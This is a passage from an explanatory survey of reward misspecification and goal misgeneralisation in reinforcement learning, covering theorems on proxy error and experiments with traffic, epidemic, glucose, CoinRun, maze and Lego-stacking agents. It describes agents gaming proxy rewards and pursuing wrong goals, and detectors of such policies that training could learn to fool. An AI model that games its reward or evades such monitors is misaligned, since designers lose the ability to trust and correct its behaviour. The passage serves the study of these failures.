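Both gains are relative to the reference policy. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. It is 0 if the visits are the same and becomes very large if the agent spends much of its time in places the reference policy seldom reaches.

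If we measure both rewards in standard deviations above their averages under the reference policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, where r is the correlation between the two rewards. The remainder has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. When the agent's visits to states and actions shift, the remainder's average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new visit distribution from the reference policy's. Any gain in the proxy beyond this limit must come from the true reward.

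In the example, an agent that always chooses B has a χ² of about 1. The bound then guarantees a gain of at least 0.47 standard deviations in true reward, and the actual gain is 0.85. For an agent that always chooses C, χ² is 999. The bound now permits a fall of about 22 standard deviations, and the actual fall is about 17. So the same proxy is safe for a small change in behaviour and disastrous for a large one. (Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a penalty on unfamiliar visits during training.)

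### Small on average and small everywhere

Rewards learned from data can also have a small average error but a large error in a few situations. A reward model's training error is an average over the situations in its data set. Suppose one in 10,000 of these is dangerous and has a true reward of −1, but the model predicts 2. If the model is perfect everywhere else, its average error is only 0.0003. If every other predicted reward is below 2, an agent optimising the model's predictions will go to the dangerous situation and stay there if it can. Its *regret*, meaning the shortfall from the best achievable true return, can then be as large as the environment allows.

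Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this for a simple model in which an agent optimises over states of the world. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, where the true value of each setting is a number from 0 to 1:

| Setting of the switches | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
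| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is wrong about one setting in four, and optimising it causes the crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so with 20 switches a proxy could be right about all but one of roughly a million settings and still score the crash highest. Cross and colleagues prove that a single error is enough whenever no state has the perfect value of 1. If some states do have it, the proxy must also undervalue all of them, since any that kept its score would tie with the crash. The number of errors needed therefore grows with the number of perfect states.

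In worlds that vary continuously, where values change smoothly from state to state, a proxy can be wrong about an arbitrarily small share of states and still lead to the worst possible one. One such proxy copies the true value function but adds a thin spike of height 1 over the worst state. Narrowing the spike reduces the share of wrong states, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser still reaches the worst state.

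The construction shows that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it does not estimate how often training produces them. They describe their spiked proxy as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which reward functions a training process tends to learn, which their model does not describe.

A limit on the *largest* error gives a real guarantee. Suppose the proxy is never off by more than m in any state. Over a discounted attempt, the errors can add up to at most m/(1 − γ), so a policy's proxy return and true return differ by no more than that. The policy that is best on the proxy may be overrated by this amount, and the truly best policy may be underrated by the same amount. The regret is therefore at most

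2m / (1 − γ)

If the parcel robot's reward is never off by more than 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the robot's regret is at most 0.02, compared with a best return of 0.48. In this sense, a slightly wrong reward is safe to optimise. A low average error can give the same guarantee only if the data cover every situation. With 10,000 equally common situations, the average error must be below 0.0000001 to ensure that no single error exceeds 0.001.

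Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies rarely meet such a standard, because they can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The factor 1/(1 − γ) also matters, since an agent can collect a small error repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the agent can get a large reward M by reaching its final goal, but doing so commits it to a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy mistakenly adds a reward for an intermediate goal, which is small compared with M. By staying at the intermediate goal, the agent can average M/20 per step, which is more than it would average by going on to the final goal.

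Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that correcting the reward for a few transitions may be enough to restore the best behaviour, even if the original reward led to very poor behaviour. The difficulty is finding those transitions.

### Leaving something out

Many faulty rewards measure several things correctly and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about, all competing for limited resources. The true reward is the person's utility, which rises with every attribute. The agent's proxy reward includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes.

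If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

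Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The system continues past this point because the proxy is still rising. If attributes cannot fall below 0, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at 0, and a true utility of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

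The loss in this example is bounded, but the main theorem covers unbounded losses, which can arise with just two attributes, a and k. In one such case, the agent can exchange one unit of k for one unit of a, and true utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−k), so each successive exchange adds less utility through a and removes more through k. With both attributes at 0, utility is −2. If the proxy depends only on a, the agent keeps making exchanges. Utility is about −148 after five of them and continues to fall without limit.

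This result depends on two conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, which is typically true when attributes have diminishing returns. If true utility in the two-attribute case were a + k, the exchanges would not reduce it, however many the agent made. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must have room to decrease a lot. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its proxy and that the designer never revises it.

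Cross and colleagues report a criticism by the philosopher Neth (2026), who argued that the model covers too narrow a range of proxies, because a realistic proxy might include everything that matters in a simplified form. They respond with a second theorem, about proxies that rise with every attribute but weigh them differently from the true utility. A restaurant agent whose proxy rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely if the proxy gives enough weight to meals. The damage is limited in this case because the agent ends up in a state where no attribute could rise without another falling. It can therefore do no worse than the worst of those states, though that may still be a very bad compromise.

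### Training that stops short of the optimum

Several of these theorems describe an agent that optimises its proxy perfectly, which no real training run does. Imperfect optimisation can make a faulty reward safer. A spike in the reward that covers a millionth of the states does no harm if the agent never finds it. But a better learning algorithm or a longer run might find it, so a reward that was safe for one agent may be unsafe for its successor. Skalse and colleagues adopted their strict definition partly because training often gets stuck at mediocre policies, then improves suddenly, and the agent's behaviour changes.

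Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that limited optimisation can be reliably useful. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true utility gained from it per unit of resources. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and the agent wastes nothing, then any rise in the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to the start. In the recommendation example, the proxy includes revenue and engagement, which are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being at the start. This advantage shrinks as revenue and engagement grow, and disappears when all four attributes equal 5. A designer who kept checking could stop optimising at that point, or switch to a new proxy whenever the sensitivities changed order. To do this, the designer must know how much each attribute matters at each moment, including the ones that were too hard to measure.

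Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by asking how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain. Their baseline is the best a policy can do without knowing anything about its environment or what people want. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but harmless. For a fully capable agent to stay above a safety threshold, its proxy must identify safe outcomes, with enough alternatives in case some are unattainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this takes an impractical amount of information in complex environments.

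The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about another. This is a severe assumption, because reward models are useful for their ability to generalise from one situation to similar ones. A second version of the theorem lets the proxy generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

With less optimisation, much less information is enough. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty of varying strength for departing from the baseline. If some baseline policies turn out better than others, then however little information is allowed, some combination of proxy and penalty strength beats the baseline. The theorem does not identify either of them. A designer who trains on a proxy because the true reward is unavailable also cannot directly see when the true reward has stopped rising.

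## What happens in control tasks when the designer writes the wrong reward?

The theorems above don't establish how often a plausible reward goes wrong under an ordinary, imperfect training algorithm, or whether a better algorithm does more harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on these questions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote true rewards and a total of nine misspecified proxies for four simulated tasks, then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the corresponding true reward.

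In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of one or a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. It observes only the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front and behind. The epidemic task simulates infections in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing rules, of which there are five. In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

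### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies by the designer's mistake. A proxy has the *wrong weights* if it includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising sharp acceleration too little. It has the *wrong concept* (they call this an ontological error) if it replaces the quantity the designer cares about with a different one, such as commuting time with average speed. It has the *wrong scope* if it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

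| Task | Error in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall as models grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
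| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to low true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at some model size. Only one of the four weighting errors did harm, compared with three of the four conceptual errors, but nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish a pattern. The five-in-nine failure rate is also not an estimate of how often real designers' rewards fail.

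### The car that would not merge

The clearest case is the blocked on-ramp, familiar from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, where the designer rewards average speed as a proxy for commuting time. Small policies let the autonomous car merge, which slows the traffic behind it a little. Larger policies stop the car on the ramp so that the cars on the main road, which are far more numerous, do not have to slow down.

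Average speed can rise even as the average commute gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and an eleventh wants to join. If it merges, everyone drives at 25, so the average speed is 25. If it stops, ten cars drive at 30 and one at 0, so the average is 300/11, or about 27.3. Over one kilometre, stopping saves the ten drivers about 6.7 seconds each, or 67 seconds in total. Once the stopped car has lost more than that, the average commute is longer than if it had merged, but the average speed stays higher however long it waits.

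Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their models by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In the merge case, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped when models reached a threshold size. They call such a sudden change a *phase transition*. Below the threshold, cars merged normally, and extrapolating from those smaller models would not have predicted the change.

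The on-ramp result has held up in later work. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same behaviour, as do Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who reused the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks.

### Whose reward is the true one?

The epidemic and glucose results are harder to interpret because they depend on the choice of true reward. In the epidemic task, a larger model trained on a reward that left out political costs imposed restrictions earlier than a smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because restrictions imposed before people can see signs of an outbreak may cause unrest. A designer who gave unrest little weight would prefer the larger model.

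The glucose proxy rewarded a low risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger models reduced that risk, but they used more insulin to do so. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the expected cost to a patient who cannot easily afford treatment, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger model's treatment still cost more overall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed the roles, making the patient's health the true reward and low cost the priority of the faulty proxy. Both versions show that optimising one aim can damage another, but neither establishes which aim a doctor should have. A policy that counts as reward hacking in one version may be the intended behaviour in the other.

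### Where nothing went wrong, and other tests of capability

In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Although shooting enemies earns points, the true reward did not fall as models grew, because larger models generally flew better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, which earns a high proxy reward. The "no" in the table describes the trend across model sizes, not whether any agent hacked its reward.

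A larger model is not necessarily a more capable one, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid with too little weight on smooth movement, proxy and true reward rose together at first. With further training, the proxy kept rising and the true reward fell. The table lists this proxy as harmless because it did no harm as *model size* increased.
- **Action resolution.** In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly unchanged and lowered the true reward.
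- **Observation quality.** In the epidemic task, they tested more of the population at random, so the agent had better information. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

The training-time result fits the usual account, in which an agent gains proxy reward at the expense of true reward. The results for finer control and better information fit it less well, because the agents gained almost nothing on the proxy. A possible explanation is that many policies score about equally on the proxy, and these changes happened to move the agent towards policies with lower true reward.

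A designer might not have spotted the problem with these proxies by checking how well they tracked the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each policy they checked, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was highest. In most cases it was clearly positive, and hacking still occurred. The correlation fell between the two measurements but remained high. Merge, the study's best-known example, was the only case tested with a negative correlation, so this check would have given the clearest warning there.

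### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

Even if the true reward is rarely available, a designer might notice that a policy behaves oddly. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly for detecting such policies. A detector receives a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must judge whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones.

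Their baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

where P(a) and Q(a) are the two policies' probabilities of action a. (For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.) If one policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. If they agree exactly, it is 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is another measure of the same kind. A detector then takes either the mean of these differences over the run or their range.

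The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task and error | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, concept | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
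| Bottleneck, weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, concept | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and the mean-based detectors scored close to chance on the task where the car would not merge. The samples are also small. The first row has only 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so ranking a single pair differently would change the score by almost 5 percentage points.

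Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. These scores make the detectors look better than they are. On the first task, all three detectors have a best F1 of 0.824, but flagging every policy gives the same score, because seven of the ten are problematic. The range-based detector also does no better than flagging every policy on the second and fourth tasks.

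More basically, such detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not how harmful it is. A policy that greatly improves on the trusted one may therefore look as suspicious as one that hacks its reward. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that using a detector's score as a training penalty would optimise the agent against the detector, which would then have to withstand attempts to fool it.

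### The arm that flipped the brick

Unlike Pan and colleagues, who wrote faulty rewards on purpose, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wrote some by accident in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise matched the task, but an arm that moved at random almost never stacked anything, so it learned nothing.

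They therefore added rewards for the intermediate stages: 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking it. They also added terms that rose smoothly as the arm or brick got closer to its target. With all of these, the arm learned the whole task. On the way to that design, three things went wrong:

- The arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. If the program measures height at the underside, for example, turning the brick over raises that point without any lifting.
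- The arm learned a grip that earned the reaching and grasping rewards but was unsuitable for stacking.
- The arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

The flipped brick is a fault in measurement, but the refusal to let go is less clearly a misspecification. Under the final reward values, a stacked brick earns four times as much per step as a held one, so the best policy would stack it. But the agent first has to give up the reward it already receives for holding the brick, and it may never discover the larger reward for stacking.

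Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid the intermediate rewards. They started each attempt at a random point along a run by an already trained controller, sometimes with the brick almost in place. The simple reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and every training run learned the task within a million steps. This needs a person or program that can already do the task at least partly, but it leaves the designer with far less reward to get wrong. (Errors in rewards learned from camera images are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

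### How many crashes would a driving reward accept?

Published rewards for autonomous driving contain similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications and presents eight checks for finding errors in a reward. At least 13 of the 19 used rewards that depended on how the car drove as well as on the results, for example by penalising lane changes. This penalty discourages a car from changing lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one racing study, the researchers noted that their cars took poor lines through corners partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

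One of the checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could do the calculation gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator gives 1 for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns 501 under this reward, and staying parked earns 0.

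The two rewards that passed this check can still accept a great many crashes. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that an attempt ends after 20 seconds. The returns, without discounting, are then:

- successful crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
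- crash halfway across: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Let q be the share of crossings that end in a crash. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q = −1

which gives q = 1.8/10.9, or about 16.5%. The reward therefore ranks driving above staying parked as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. With crossings of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

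This is the highest crash rate at which crossing still scores at least as well as staying parked. It doesn't predict how often a trained car would crash, since fewer collisions still earn a higher reward. The rate also depends on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. If the limit were 60 seconds, as it was for intersections with a blocked view, the penalty for staying parked would be 3 instead of 1, and the acceptable crash rate would rise to about 35%. Lowering it to one in a million under the original limit would require a collision penalty of about 1.8 million.

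Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. They consider the objection that a heavy collision penalty could teach a beginner never to move. They suggest starting training from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. A penalty that stayed low would suit the agent only while it was a beginner.

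### Designing rewards by trial and error

For eight of the publications in the driving review, researchers described how they chose their rewards. In all eight cases, they trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how this trial and error affects rewards.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and it is hungry again as soon as it stops eating. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

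Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward, agents were well fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps over all of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only about 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. No sensible designer would choose many of the 5,196 rewards, which might have weakened the correlation. But the rankings also mostly disagreed between learning algorithms when the team tested 107 expert-written rewards.

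Those experts were 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The results were poor for such a small task:

- 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.
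- Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. This means that a reward they had tried and abandoned did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

The overfitting figure uses a fairly low threshold, an average of four extra well-fed steps per attempt, but some gaps were much larger. One expert tried a reward that produced 138,092 well-fed steps with one algorithm, then dropped it for a reward that produced 1,031.

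Most experts (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. But an agent maximises its total reward, and by staying at the water it could collect 0.3 at every step, whereas a trip to the food risked −1 a step if it became thirsty on the way. The best policy under this reward was therefore to drink forever. Boat Race involves the same oversight, as each reward seems sensible on its own but the agent can collect it repeatedly.

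These results come from one grid world, but in other tasks too, a reward can be correct where the designer tests it and wrong elsewhere. The situations that expose the error may look easy. In a test in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a nearly empty road with two other cars exposed a reward flaw that made an autonomous car crash. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's preferences, which would let designers check a reward without relying on what one algorithm happens to learn. Reward design is still largely manual, and *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes designing helpful extra rewards as a task that often takes substantial expertise and effort.

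### Does greater capability always make matters worse?

Pan and colleagues' results show that greater capability can do harm. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them first-hand from the researchers involved. They argue that the abilities of newer models can "supercharge" old failures. They selected the accounts for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often capability does harm.

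There is also good evidence that capability can help. Four of the nine proxies did no harm as models grew, and the Riverraid agents that flew better also scored better despite an odd reward. Even where the true reward eventually fell, some training was better than none. When the reward is right, weaker agents do worse. For example, when Juliani and colleagues hid the angle of one joint from a simulated hopping robot, its performance fell by more than half.

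The effect of extra capability depends on which new behaviours it makes possible. In Riverraid, flying well raised both the proxy reward and the true reward. In the merge case, larger models found a way to raise the proxy reward that lowered the true one. Designers usually cannot tell in advance which outcome they will get. Designing rewards by trial and error may make this worse, as Knox and colleagues suspect that people typically tune a reward on short runs and then train the final agent for longer.

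Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this kind of extended training on rewards they had repaired. Their method learns a correction to the proxy reward from judgements about whether a run of the agent or a run of a reference policy is better. A program made these judgements using the true reward. When they trained new agents on the corrected rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance on the true reward stayed the same or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the glucose task.

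## Why can an agent trained on a correct reward pursue the wrong goal?

Fixing a reward helps only if the reward is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on correct rewards, and the agents still learned to skilfully pursue something else. They used modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

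### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the attempt. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent was a neural network that saw only the screen image and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

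Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward for reaching the coin was still 10, wherever the coin lay. The agent had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin had at least a small influence on where the agent went.

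### What ignoring the coin costs

The training reward does little to discourage this behaviour, as a small example shows. A coin worth 1 replaces the parcel in the top right corner of the parcel robot's five-by-five grid, and there is no discounting. The agent learns to walk up the left edge and then along the top edge to the corner. In training it scores 1 every time, the best possible score.

Now suppose the coin lies at random in one of the 24 cells other than the starting cell. The agent's route passes through eight of them, so it scores one third on average. An agent that looked for the coin would still score 1.

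If 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the average training return of the agent that ignores the coin would be

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/3 ≈ 0.987

Ignoring the coin therefore reduces the agent's reward by only about 0.013. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer. Doing so in a larger share of levels reduced it further.

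A likely reason for this large effect is that training changes the agent where it can still gain reward. Once the agent on the grid scores 1 in all the ordinary levels, it can improve only in the random levels, where looking for the coin would raise its average score from one third to 1. It also gets plenty of practice in the random levels, since 2% of 100,000 is about 2,000.

A *distinguishing level* is a training situation in which pursuing the wrong goal costs true reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that such levels may be too rare to help. Their theorem concerns returns between 0 and 1 and a training process that accepts any policy within some margin of the best average return. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin, the process may accept a policy that pursues the wrong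 goal everywhere. In the grid example, a process with a margin of 0.02 could stop at the agent that ignores the coin. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the CoinRun result shows that training sometimes does better. (A later section covers their remedy, which looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short.)

### Cheese in the corner

The second game is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

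Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the size of the region. Mice trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

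Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at one of these mice in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it did not simply ignore cheese outside the corner.

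The mouse's choices also followed a pattern. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, but a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, helped predict the choice even when Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. The mouse therefore seems to respond to cheese that looks close.

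Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. By changing one of that layer's 32,768 activations, they could often steer the mouse to a location they chose. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

This mixture makes sense given the mouse's training. If the cheese is always somewhere in the top right region, a mouse can do well by heading there and turning towards the cheese once it is near. Training would penalise this strategy little. This may also explain why the mice kept using location even when the cheese was not always in the corner, since it was still always in the region.

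Langosco and colleagues built another maze, in which one object had the target's colour and another had its shape, to test which of the two an agent would follow. The next section discusses the result.

### Keys and chests

In the third game, which takes place in a maze, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key. Opening a chest earns a reward, but picking up a key earns nothing. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

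Suppose a training level has ten chests and five keys. Every key will open a chest, so the agent benefits from collecting them all. In a test level with five chests and ten keys, five of the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. This delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying, and spent the rest of the attempt on this, leaving chests unopened.

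In CoinRun, moving right just happened to lead to the coin. Here, the agent actually needed keys to earn reward, but it kept collecting them when they no longer helped. Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because the agent came across them more often than it received a reward.

### Two parts of one agent, two wrong goals

The agents in these games have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to a higher return than the critic estimated. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic's estimate.

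Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent separately. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than earlier, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the image most affected the estimates. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the maps alone can't show that the coin had no effect.

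If the actor had the same goal as the critic, it would run to the end wall and stay there. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept moving right. In the run they show in detail, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but the reward was for reaching the coin. In training, the wall was solid and the coin lay beside it, so all three goals required the same actions and training could not distinguish between them. Training also included no permeable walls, so the test shows how the actor and critic each extend what they learned to an unfamiliar situation.

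Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation, so examining an agent's critic might not reveal the problem.

### Following a misleading partner

Langosco and colleagues set out to produce these failures. By contrast, the agent described earlier, which followed an "anti-expert" around coloured spheres, came from a project to create agents that learn by watching others (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022).

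In that project, nobody told the agent the correct order. For n spheres there are (n − 1)! possible cyclic orders, and two of them are correct, because the agent may go round in either direction. The chance of guessing a correct order is therefore

2 / (n − 1)!

An agent that guesses the route has a one in three chance of being right with four spheres, one in 12 with five, and one in 60 with six. Following the expert bot worked much better than guessing. The researchers encouraged this by building in a tendency to pay attention to the expert. They also removed the expert partway through attempts, so the agent learned to remember the route.

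The expert always knew a correct order, so in training, following the partner also meant visiting the spheres in the correct order. The two goals required different behaviour only when Shah and colleagues introduced the anti-expert. The agent could have recovered at any time, because the rules treat a wrong sphere as a fresh start. But its partner had been reliable in training, so the agent had little need to learn to treat penalties as a sign that the partner was wrong.

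Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model, Gopher, without any reinforcement learning on the task. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were no unknowns, it still asked at least one pointless question, such as "What's 6?". The ten examples fitted both "ask for the values you need" and "always ask something before answering".

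### When can this happen?

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralisation:

- Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions, which fall apart when conditions change.
- There must be a proxy goal that goes along with the reward in training but comes apart from it in the new conditions. An agent that scores well in training must be pursuing something that goes along with the reward there.

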